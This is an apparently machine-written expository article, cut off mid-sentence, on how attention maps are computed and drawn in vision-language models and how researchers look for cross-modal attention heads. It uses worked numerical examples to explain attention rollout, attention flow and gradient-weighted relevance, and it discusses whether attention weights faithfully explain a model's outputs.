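# Attention maps and cross-modal attention heads in vision-language models, and how far attention explains the output

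## How vision-language models combine image and text, and what an attention weight is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and, in most current models, produces text. Given a photograph and the question "What colour is the bird?", it might answer "red". Nearly all VLMs are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to move information between parts of the input. Attention produces numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights. The weights for parts of the image are easy to overlay on it as a heatmap, called an attention map. This map looks much like a record of which parts of the image the model used when it wrote a word.

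In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and mentioned, as a side benefit, that it "could yield more interpretable models". Researchers still dispute whether attention weights show what drives a vision-language model's output. To follow that dispute, readers need to know how an image enters the model and what an attention weight measures.

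### From pixels to image tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. A text token stands for a word or part of a word. The usual method for turning images into tokens comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch's pixel values into a vector, and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to give it a fixed size. It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many attention studies use, divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches, which gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 image tokens.

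These vectors then pass through the layers of a vision encoder, where every patch can exchange information with every other patch. After the encoder, the vector at the bird's position may hold information about the branch, and vice versa. An image token therefore matches a patch by position but not necessarily by content, yet a heatmap colours that patch's square whatever the token contains.

The grid also differs between models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how InternVL3.5 takes an image of 448 × 448 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one, leaving 256 tokens. Each token then covers 28 × 28 pixels. Other models split a large image into several views and encode each separately. The LLaVA-NeXT set-up in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) uses five views of 576 tokens each, for a total of 2,880.

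### Where the text meets the image

The first transformer VLMs were encoders that processed a sentence and an image together. They represented the image as objects rather than patches, using one vector for each region proposed by a separate detector. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) put regions and words into a single sequence and ran one transformer over all of it. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) first processed the two separately, with nine layers for the words and five for 36 detected objects, then used five layers in which words attend to objects and objects to words. Neither model was designed mainly to write text. In pre-training, LXMERT picked its answers from a table of 9,500 candidates.

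A cross-modal head is an attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) said to specialise in moving information between image and text. The significance of finding one depends on whether the model has one stream or two. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) points out that in a two-stream model such as LXMERT, a token can attend at any one step only to its own modality or only to the other, so some heads are cross-modal by design. UNITER, a single-stream model, has no such constraint, so a head there that mostly links image regions to words is a product of training.

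A later family of models added layers to a text model for reading the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, inserted a cross-attention layer into every block of the text network. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, placed new cross-attention layers between the layers of an existing language model and left that model's own weights unchanged. This design makes the attention weights harder to interpret. In the cross-attention layers, the text attends only to image tokens, so the weights on the image sum to 1 even when the next word is "the" and the image has no bearing on it. Flamingo also first condenses each image into 64 tokens using learned queries. These tokens no longer correspond to patches, so a heatmap needs an extra step to map the weights back onto the image. Finally, Flamingo multiplies the output of each new layer by a learned gate that starts at zero,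 so the weights on the image have no effect on the output at the start of training, even though they sum to 1.

The design that is now common omits the special layers. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which multiplies the output of an existing vision encoder by a learned matrix, so that each image vector has the size of a word vector, and puts the results into the language model's input next to the question. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. The language model then processes image tokens with the same attention heads it uses for text. No heads are assigned to vision in advance, so researchers look for the ones that came to handle it during training. The weights on image and text tokens together sum to 1, so a head can put almost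 all its weight on the text.

Qwen3-VL, the model in several of the newer head studies, follows this plan but also adds visual features inside the language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one image token, and other mergers take features from three depths of the vision encoder and add them to the image tokens at the first three layers of the language model. IBM's Granite models do something similar, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen's later additions keep the same grid and token count. Each square of a heatmap therefore still matches the same part of the image, although the token for that square gains new visual content in those layers.

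*Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the language model in Qwen3.5 as having three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead of computing a softmax weight for each pair of tokens. In the 32-layer version, therefore, only 8 layers produce the softmax weights that attention maps in the rest of this literature show.

### The attention formula

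In full attention the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors. The query describes what the token is searching for, the key describes what it offers to a search, and the value is the content it hands over if another token attends to it. (These are glosses; training sets the matrices, and nothing forces them to have a tidy meaning.) Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Vaswani and colleagues write

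$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. $QK^T$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a score for how well the two match. Long vectors tend to give large dot products, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets that. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the weights for one query are positive and add up to 1.

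The query token is the one whose attention we are reading, here a token at the end of the question about the bird. Let its query be $q = (2, 0, 1, 1)$, so $d = 4$ and $\sqrt{d} = 2$. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose this token can attend to only three tokens, each with a value vector of two numbers.

| Token | Key | Dot product with $q$ | Divided by 2 | $e$ to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
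| Image token on the bird | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| Image token on the sky | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| Text token "colour" | (0, 3, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (2, 2) |

The head's output for this query token is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (2, 2), or about (0.85, 0.42). An attention map would show a bright square on the bird and a dimmer one on the sky, and would usually omit the word.

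Attention weights are relative, so removing the sky token raises the bird's weight from 0.67 to 0.88 even though the bird and the question are unchanged. A weight also sets only the proportion of a token's value vector that enters the sum, so a token with a large value vector can contribute a larger share of the result than its weight.

Models that write text add a rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens cannot attend to the question, so their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. The text tokens that follow must then pick out the part of the picture that matters for the question.

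### Heads, layers and the residual stream

Each layer runs this calculation many times in parallel, and each parallel unit, with its own learned matrices, is an attention head. The notation (layer, head) identifies one of them, so (24, 7) is head 7 of layer 24. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, write out what a layer does to the vector $x_i$ of token $i$, here in slightly simplified notation:

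$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_i + \text{FFN}(\hat{x}_i)$$

The feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token separately. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. After the final layer, the model predicts the next word from the last token's residual stream.

Visual information can reach the answer by more than one route, because each layer adds its output to the token representations and passes them to the next layer. The last token may attend directly to the bird in the image. Or the token "bird" in the question may pick up the colour in layer 12, and the last token may get it from there in layer 20 without giving the image any weight. A map of the last token's attention to the image would miss this second route.

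Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 attention heads, 32 in each of its 36 layers (Gandikota and Bau, 2026, *Gaze Heads*), while the base version of UNITER had 144. One query token in Qwen3-VL-8B therefore produces 1,152 attention maps, and a 100-token answer produces 115,200. Among that many maps, at least one is likely to highlight the bird clearly, so a single map that does so is weak evidence.

### Three claims that sound alike

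Suppose head (24, 7) puts most of its weight on the bird and the model answers "red". Three claims are now within easy reach:

1. The head looks at the bird. This is shorthand for saying that it gives the bird's image tokens a large weight, and reading off the weights settles it.
2. The model needs the head: without it, the answer would get worse.
3. The answer depends on the bird's region: with other pixels there, the model would answer differently.

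Whether a head attends to an object, whether the model needs that head, and whether the answer depends on the image are separate questions. A head can attend to a bird while a dozen others carry the same information, so the model works well without it. The model can also need a head that never attends to the bird, perhaps because that head keeps the sentence grammatical. Even when the answer is right and heads attend to the relevant part of the image, the answer may depend little on the image. Tan and Bansal list a baseline that receives only the question and scores 44.3% on VQA, a standard set of questions about images, compared with 72.5% for LXMERT with the image. On yes/no questions, the question-only baseline reaches 66.8%. A model asked about the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" from the wording alone, whatever its attention map shows.

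### Faithful and plausible explanations

The same confusion affects explanations of language models in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplied the terms that most of the field now uses. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For a heatmap, being faithful means that the output depends on the highlighted parts. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which can be tested, for instance by erasing the highlighted parts and checking whether the output changes.

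Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they can spot errors from the silly-looking highlights, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that neither human judgement nor human-made labels should enter a test of faithfulness. This rule is hard to follow in work on images, where a natural way to grade an attention map is to compare it with a box that a person drew around the right object. By their standard, such a score measures plausibility, because the model may have got "red" from somewhere else, in which case a faithful map would miss the box.

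Jacovi and Goldberg make two other points that bear on attention maps. Heatmaps fit best when parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption they report without endorsing. It fails for a question like "Which is taller, the man or the tree?", where neither region is much use without the other. They also argue for asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, because any simplified account of a large model will have counterexamples.

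### Interventions

Attention weights can show only where a head attends. Gandikota and Bau studied heads whose attention follows the part of a comic strip that the model is describing, and they write that this tracking "is correlational". To test for a causal effect, researchers change something inside the model and observe the output. Three such interventions are common.

Masking, also called attention knockout, stops chosen heads from attending to chosen tokens, usually by setting the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity, the same method used to hide later words. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that connection to produce it.

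Steering forces chosen heads to attend to a chosen region of the image, to test whether the answer changes accordingly. Gandikota and Bau add a large positive number to the attention scores of the target region's tokens before the softmax, and a large negative number to the scores of tokens from other regions.

Activation patching copies an internal value, such as one token's residual stream at one layer, from one run of the model into another. If the model switches its answer from "blue" to "red" for a picture of a blue bird after receiving a vector from a run on a picture of a red bird, that vector carried the colour.

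All three can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. Careful experimenters therefore apply the same treatment to an equal number of randomly chosen control heads and count only the difference between the two results.

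## How attention maps are drawn

An attention map of an image starts as one row of one head's weights, which is a few hundred numbers. Turning these into a coloured overlay involves several choices, and two people who choose differently can get different overlays from the same model, image and question.

### Getting the weights out

A model can answer without storing its attention weights. Fast attention routines such as FlashAttention process the weight matrix in small blocks and never store all of it, which leaves nothing to plot. A script in the Hugging Face forum post *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5* obtains the weights by loading the model with the slower "eager" routine and turning on an option that returns them for every layer. For a prompt of 640 tokens, 576 of them from the image, each of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B returns 640 × 640 weights,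 or about 420 million numbers in total.

The script then has to find the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 they form one unbroken block that starts at the prompt's image placeholder. Other models put a marker token before and after the block, and the size of the grid may change with the image. If the count is off by one, every weight moves one patch sideways, and if the grid width is wrong, the picture shears. Both mistakes are easy to miss because the result still looks like a heatmap.

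### Choosing the query token

Each token has its own row of attention weights, so the map depends on which token's row is used. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last token of the text, which may be just a full stop. They reason that this token should represent the whole sentence because it can draw on all the earlier ones. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of misleading images, instead uses the first token of the answer, such as "The" in "The bird is red".

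The phrase "the map for the word 'red'" can also mislead, because the model predicts "red" from the position just before it. Once written, "red" becomes a token with its own row of weights, but that row helps to predict what comes next. A map of what went into choosing "red" therefore needs the row for the previous position, which *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) uses for its word-by-word explanations.

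### One head or an average

People who aren't studying a particular head usually average the attention weights over all the heads in a layer, and perhaps over the layers too. Suppose that in a layer of 32 heads, one head gives a patch showing a bird a weight of 0.6 and a patch in the corner of the sky no weight. The other 31 heads each give the bird 0.002 and the corner 0.05. The averages are 0.021 for the bird and 0.048 for the corner, so the map is brighter at the corner than at the bird, even though the head that picks out the bird gives the corner no weight.

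For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang, Kim and colleagues found that the average attention map was sparse and noisy, while head 24 of layer 14 alone marked the object that the text described. Adding heads can make the result worse even when all of them are good. The same researchers summed the maps of the best heads to outline objects, and scored the outlines by their overlap with human-made ones. Across ten models, the mean score was 67.1 with three heads and 58.9 with five.

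An object can remain visible in a map averaged over all heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows three maps for each of several images, averaged over all heads, 20 selected heads, and all the other heads. In these examples, the all-heads map concentrates on the right object, but most of that concentration disappears when the 20 heads are left out. Whether the pattern from a few heads remains visible in the average depends on how large their weights are and where the other heads' weights fall. Readers therefore can't tell from an average map alone how many heads produced the pattern, even when the map highlights the right object.

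One alternative is to take the maximum over heads, as a reply to the forum post suggests. This shows whether any head gives a patch a large weight, which the mean can hide. But the maximum also exaggerates noise, because a stray weight from just one of the 32 heads is enough to make a patch bright on the map.

Drawing a map from a subset of heads helps only if the heads are well chosen. Wahba and colleagues tested this on their own maps, which they build from gradients (explained below) rather than raw weights. Averaged over six models, overlap with the named object was 36.6 with a selected subset of heads, 26.5 with every head that had a positive score, and 17.4 with a random subset the same size as the selected one.

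### From numbers to a picture

The remaining steps are image processing. To overlay the weights on the image, the plotting code arranges them in the patch grid and enlarges the grid to the image's size, so that each weight colours one square. Bilinear interpolation, a common way to enlarge the grid, blends neighbouring squares into smooth blobs. The map then seems to follow the outline of a wing, even though the data contain no detail finer than the squares.

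Many maps also go through a filter that removes isolated bright patches. Kang, Kim and colleagues blur each head's map slightly before summing. Wahba and colleagues replace each value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Without this step, their overlap score falls from 36.6 to 28.7, nearly as large a drop as when they don't select heads. Filtering can therefore account for a fair part of a map's apparent accuracy.

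The colour scale also affects what is visible. Attention from text to image is often weak, and the forum author reports that a linear scale left the plot looking black, while a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1 made the small weights visible. Another common choice is to rescale each map so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. This shows the pattern but discards the amount of attention, so a head that puts 60% of its weight on the image can produce the same picture as one that puts 1% there.

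Some patches are bright whatever the question. To remove them, *MVI-Bench* computes a second map for the same image with a generic request for a description, and divides the first map by the second:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $q'$ the generic request. If a corner patch has a weight of 0.04 with both prompts, its value on the map is 1. A bird patch whose weight rises from 0.002 with the generic request to 0.01 with the question has a value of 5, so it appears brighter than the corner, although its weight is only a quarter of the corner's. Division also exaggerates small changes in tiny weights. A patch that goes from 0.00002 to 0.0002 has a value of 10 and appears brighter than both.

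### Attention rollout and attention flow

All the maps so far plot each layer's weights as if its tokens still matched the original patches. After a few layers they no longer do, because each token also contains information from others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input.

The simpler one is attention rollout. Because of the residual stream, a token keeps something of itself at every step. To represent this, rollout averages each layer's attention matrix $A_l$ (itself usually the mean over heads) with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies the layers together:

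$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = \hat{A}_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = \hat{A}_1$$

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: image patches P1 and P2, and a text token T. In layer 1, P2 gives 0.6 to P1 and 0.4 to itself, and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, T gives 0.5 to P2 and 0.5 to itself, while both patches attend only to themselves. With rows and columns in the order P1, P2, T, averaging with the identity gives

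$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of $\hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1$ is the rollout for T. P1 gets 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, P2 gets 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, and T keeps 0.75. The raw layer-2 map has P1 at 0 and P2 at 0.5, so it misses P1, even though P1 supplied more than half of what P2 took in through attention. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, the matrix product multiplies the weights along each path between two tokens and adds the results. Here each patch has only one path to T.

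Attention flow, the second method, treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from T back to each input token. The narrowest pipe on a path limits the flow. The pipe from T to P2 carries at most 0.25, and both pipes that follow it are wider (0.3 to P1 and 0.7 to P2), so both patches get 0.25.

| Map for token T | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
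| Attention rollout | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| Attention flow | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the example, as in Abnar and Zuidema's description, attention flow spreads its values over a set of tokens, while attention rollout concentrates them on a few.

Their main test used text only. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and checked whether the attention scores ranked the words in the same order. At the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also tested a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, this time comparing the scores with gradients. All three methods correlated only weakly, at 0.09,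 0.13 and 0.14. Rollout's large improvement over raw attention in the small, single-task model therefore almost disappeared in the more realistic one.

Flow is rare in later work, probably because it requires so much computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for that reason.

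Rollout has its own problems in current vision-language models. It weights attention and identity equally by convention, but the real proportion varies with the sizes of the vectors. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that their analysis covers encoders, where every token can attend to every other. In a model that generates text, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so weight accumulates on the earliest tokens, and both methods reflect this bias unless the user corrects for it. The image usually comes before the question, and if its patches enter row by row, the top rows come first. An uncorrected rollout would therefore tend to give more weight to the image than to the question, and to the upper part of the image than to the lower.

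### Gradient-weighted relevance

Rollout also produces the same map for every answer. If the model gives similar scores to "red" and "blue", a user may want to know which patches favour "red". *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses gradients to make the map depend on the chosen answer. The gradient for an attention weight is the rate at which that answer's score would change if the weight grew slightly. A second, backward pass through the model computes these gradients for all weights at once.

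For each layer, the method multiplies every weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and takes the mean over heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $^+$ means that negative entries are set to zero. Chefer and colleagues reject a plain average over heads because heads differ in importance, and they say such an average distorts the map. With their method, a head whose weights have no effect on the answer adds almost nothing to the combined map, however bright its own map is.

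A relevance matrix $R$ then collects the result. It starts as the identity, since each token at first contains only itself, and every layer updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R$$

The product $\bar{A}R$ works like the multiplication in rollout: when T attends to P2, it also receives a share of what P2 gathered in earlier layers. The two-layer example can illustrate the rule with one head per layer and invented gradients for the answer "red": 2 on T's weight for P2, 1 on P2's weight for P1, −1 on P2's weight for itself, and 0 elsewhere. In layer 1, the weighted entry from P2 to P1 is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the entry from P2 to itself is negative, so it is dropped. P2's row of $R$ is now 0.6 for P1 and 1 for P2. In layer 2, the entry from T to P2 is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so T adds P2's row to its own and ends with 0.6 for P1 and 1 for P2. If the gradient on T's weight for P2 is negative for "blue",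 both patches get zero on the map for "blue".

This single rule is enough for models that run text and image tokens through one sequence, which includes the LLaVA design. Models with two streams, such as LXMERT, need separate matrices for each pair of modalities. When text tokens $t$ attend to image tokens $i$, the rule is

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\,\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}$$

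where $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ are rescaled records of how far words have already mixed with words and image regions with image regions. $R^{ti}$ starts at zero, because no word contains any image content at the outset. A further rule covers what comes back: image tokens that have already absorbed some text return part of it to the words.

The method grew out of *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by the same three researchers, which also needed a special backward calculation through every layer of the network. The 2021 version needs only the attention weights and their gradients, so it is much easier to apply to a new model. Because the method discards negative values, a patch that counts against "red" looks the same on the map as a patch that has no bearing on the answer. The gradient also describes the effect of only a slight change in a weight, which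 may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

### The interactive viewers of 2022 and 2024

A model with hundreds of heads produces many attention maps, so for a while researchers built browsers for them. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented one for the encoders of that period. The user first ran a model over a set of examples (100 in the demonstration) and saved its attention weights and hidden vectors. The tool then loaded this data and showed a grid with one cell for each head in each layer, coloured by a statistic such as the mean attention between image and text. After clicking a cell to open that head, the user could select a word to get a heatmap over the image, or an image patch to see the words shaded by weight. An animation stepped through the sentence word by word.

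The tool split attention into four parts: text to text, image to image, and one for each direction between text and image. Its names for the last two can mislead readers today. In its "vision-to-language" attention, a word is the query and the weights fall on the image, which Kang, Kim and colleagues call text-to-image attention. The part where the image is the query and the weights fall on words is mostly empty in current models, because the image comes before the question.

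Users could also add their own statistics to the grid. Aflalo and colleagues added one that compared each head's heatmap for a person with that person's outline in the image, and used it to find a few heads that matched well. A separate panel plotted the hidden vectors of words and patches in two dimensions, so a user could click on "plants" and find the nearest image patch in the whole set of examples. The researchers also used the heatmaps to explain errors. When asked about the colour of an outfit, the model answered "white", and the heatmap was bright on white feathers instead of the maroon dress. The model plausibly took the colour from the feathers, but the researchers did not test this, for instance by changing the feathers' colour.

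*LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to chat models such as LLaVA. The user uploaded an image, asked a question, and picked words from the reply to see their attention to the image for any head and layer. Picking image patches instead showed how strongly each word of the reply attended to them. The tool also drew Chefer-style relevance maps, calculated back through both the language model and the vision encoder to account for the mixing between patches inside the encoder.

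A third view was meant to show the tokens whose removal would change a word. For "yellow" in "The man's shirt is yellow", the software took the 50 image tokens with the highest attention, inferred a dependency graph from the last layer's weights, and marked the tokens closest to the word in that graph. These marks were predictions from attention alone, and the demonstration did not include masking the tokens to see whether "yellow" changes.

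The tool's most useful feature may be its plain image editor. In one case study, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that a garbage truck's door was open or closed depending on which the question suggested, and the relevance scores were higher for the text than for the image. In another, the researchers recoloured a man's shirt to purple and then to green. The answer changed to match each time, and the scores were higher for the image. The maps are consistent with the model relying on the text in the first case and the image in the second, but the evidence that it used the shirt comes from the recolouring.

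### What researchers use now

Both viewers are now obsolete, though the calculations behind them are still in use. Recent papers tend to describe their own short procedures, and toolkits have shifted towards extracting models' internal outputs. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) released one such toolkit, VLM-Lens, in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*. It extracts outputs from any layer of 16 open models and their variants through a common interface, and leaves the analysis to the user.

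Averaging over heads is still common. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) averages the heads at each layer and draws a link between two image patches wherever the mean weight reaches 0.1. In a layer of 32 heads, a head that puts all its weight on one patch adds only 0.03 to the mean. A link therefore needs at least four heads, and these graphs leave out attention patterns that occur in only one.

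Rollout is still used mainly in vision encoders whose patches can all attend to each other, where it fits best. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to the last layers of the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 to see which parts of the image contribute to each of the 256 tokens passed to the language model. It keeps only the heads with the most concentrated attention, rather than averaging all of them.

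*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) computes one number per output token instead of drawing a map. It adds up the token's attention weights on all the image tokens and averages the sum over layers. Plotting these numbers can show attention to the image fading over a long answer, but not which parts of the image still receive attention.

The newest methods for explaining a single word, including WISH, start from gradients or internal activations rather than raw attention weights. Wahba and colleagues still run raw attention and Chefer's relevance maps on Qwen3-VL-8B and five other models as baselines for their own method.

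## Finding cross-modal heads by observing where they look

A VLM produces too many attention maps to inspect one by one, so researchers looking for cross-modal heads score each head from its attention weights, combine the scores over many images, and study the highest-ranked heads. They don't change anything inside the model while it runs.

### Image-to-text heads in UNITER

Cao and colleagues made an early search of this kind in UNITER, using photographs with captions in which annotators had linked phrases to the image regions they describe. For a given photograph, they counted a head as an image-to-text head if at least one image region gave more than half of its attention to the caption:

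$$\exists v \in V: \quad \sum_{t \in T} \alpha_{v \to t} > 0.5$$

Here $V$ is the set of image regions, $T$ the set of text tokens, and $\alpha_{v \to t}$ the weight that region $v$ gives to token $t$. One head met this condition in 92% of the photographs, and some never did. Only about 22 of the 144 heads (15%) met it in more than half of the photographs.

The condition is lenient because a single region is enough to meet it. UNITER receives several dozen regions per photograph, so a head can qualify even when almost all of them attend to each other. The words also don't have to be related to the region.

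Cao and colleagues addressed that with a second test, which compared how much attention each region gave to the phrase that described it and to a random noun phrase. For animals, the best head gave the right phrase an average weight of 0.285, against 0.139 for a random one. For people, the figures were 0.165 and 0.106. Head (9, 12) had the highest weight in all four cases, so a good part of its attention goes to noun phrases whether or not they fit the region.

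These averages were not enough to detect whether a phrase and a region belonged together. Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier for this task on the weights of all 144 heads, and it was right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did much better at sorting linked pairs into eight categories such as people or vehicles (75%, against 12.5% for guessing). The weights therefore carry information about a pair's category, but very little about whether the pair matches.

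Cao and colleagues also added up the attention from a special token whose final vector UNITER uses as a summary of the whole input. More of this attention went to the text than to the image, especially in the middle layers, and they inferred that the model relies more on text for its decisions. They did not test this inference by changing the image or the text.

The clearest results here concern attention from image regions to words. Attention from words to image regions was weaker, with weights of 0.137 for animals and 0.060 for people. Current models that place the image before the question have only this weaker kind, so the heads that Cao and colleagues found are a precedent for today's cross-modal heads but not the same thing.

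### Scoring heads against outlines

A head with high attention between image and text does not necessarily attend to the right object. Aflalo and colleagues showed this in their demonstration of VL-InterpreT by ranking the heads of KD-VLP, another encoder, in two ways. Head (11, 8) had the highest mean attention between image and text, while head (8, 9) scored particularly high on the Spearman correlation between heatmaps and people's outlines.

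Spearman correlation compares the order of values and, like a rescaled map, ignores their size. It therefore measures where attention goes, while the other metric measures how much attention crosses between the modalities, so there is no reason to expect the same head to rank first on both.

In *FiVL*, Aflalo, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) applied the outline measure to LLaVA-1.5-7B. To get outlines for many kinds of words, they had GPT-4o pick out expressions from the text of each question and answer that should require the image. A pair of vision models then drew a mask for each expression. Over 500 samples, the researchers correlated each head's attention from the expression's tokens with the mask and singled out heads (10, 6) and (14, 11). For the word "girl" in an answer about a man and a little girl, both heads' attention maps are bright on the girl.

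The masks are unreliable ground truth. Twelve annotators checked 557 samples and judged only 58% of the masks relevant to their expression, partly because some expressions are hard to locate in an image (GPT-4o had picked phrases like "mental game"). These errors probably lower every head's score, and they could also favour heads that attend to large, central objects regardless of the word.

The best heads are also in different layers in the two studies. In KD-VLP, the average correlation was below 0.1 in early layers and above 0.5 in the middle and later ones. FiVL describes the strongest heads in LLaVA as being in the early layers, although layers 10 and 14 are not far from the middle of a 32-layer model. FiVL suggests that the small network between the vision encoder and the language model has already aligned the image with the text, so the language model can match words to patches sooner.

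### Visual heads and model families

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo et al., 2024) compared nine LLaVA variants built on four families of language model. The study used counting questions whose answer is a single digit from 1 to 7, so that each answer has only one query token. For 5,700 questions, it recorded how much attention weight each head gave to the whole image and to the region the question was about.

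The heads with high weights on the image, which Bi and colleagues call visual heads, clustered in certain layers. Attention to the image was high in the first layers, dropped, rose again and then tapered off, except in a few heads near the output. Drawing a box around the relevant region hardly changed which heads attended to the image, and it did not shift their attention into the box. Naming the object in the question made additional heads, such as (30, 12), attend to the image, so whether a head counts as visual can depend on how the question is worded.

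The pattern also changed on other benchmarks, so Bi and colleagues added a measure of how concentrated the attention is:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{H}}{\log_2 N}, \qquad \mathcal{H} = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log_2 \alpha_j$$

The sum runs over $N$ tokens with weights $\alpha_j$ (a tiny constant, left out here, avoids taking the logarithm of zero). With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give $\mathcal{H} = 2$ and $C = 0$. Two weights of 0.5 give $C = 0.5$, and a single weight of 1 gives $C = 1$. The final score is a head's weight on the image multiplied by $1 + C \cdot f(l)$, where $f(l)$ shrinks as the layer number $l$ grows. Bi and colleagues chose this factor to make up for the diffuse attention of early layers. The factor also favours early heads by construction, so a ranking with many early heads at the top is weak evidence that the model processes visual information early.

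In their most quoted result, the correlation of head scores was above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between models from different families. The high correlation within families suggests that visual heads come largely from the language model, which existed before the vision encoder was attached. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* found similar agreement between models that share a language model but have different vision encoders.

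The second figure is easier to misread. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping heads 7 and 12 along with their matrices leaves the model's output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect similar heads to have the same numbers in two unrelated language models. A correlation near zero shows that a list of heads from one family is useless for another, but both families may still contain heads that behave alike.

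### Localization heads

Kang and colleagues looked for heads whose attention could locate an object well enough to draw a box around it. Their images come from RefCOCO, a dataset where a short phrase such as "third from right" identifies one object in a photograph. They read each head's attention from the last token of the phrase and applied two criteria.

The first is the attention sum, the total weight that the head gives to the image. This sum is small for most heads. Kang and colleagues sorted the heads by their average sum and put the cut-off where the resulting curve bends most sharply, which was 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

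The second criterion, spatial entropy, measures whether the bright patches form one lump. The procedure marks every patch whose weight is above the map's mean, groups marked patches that touch (diagonally counts), and compares the sizes of the groups $C_1, \dots, C_N$:

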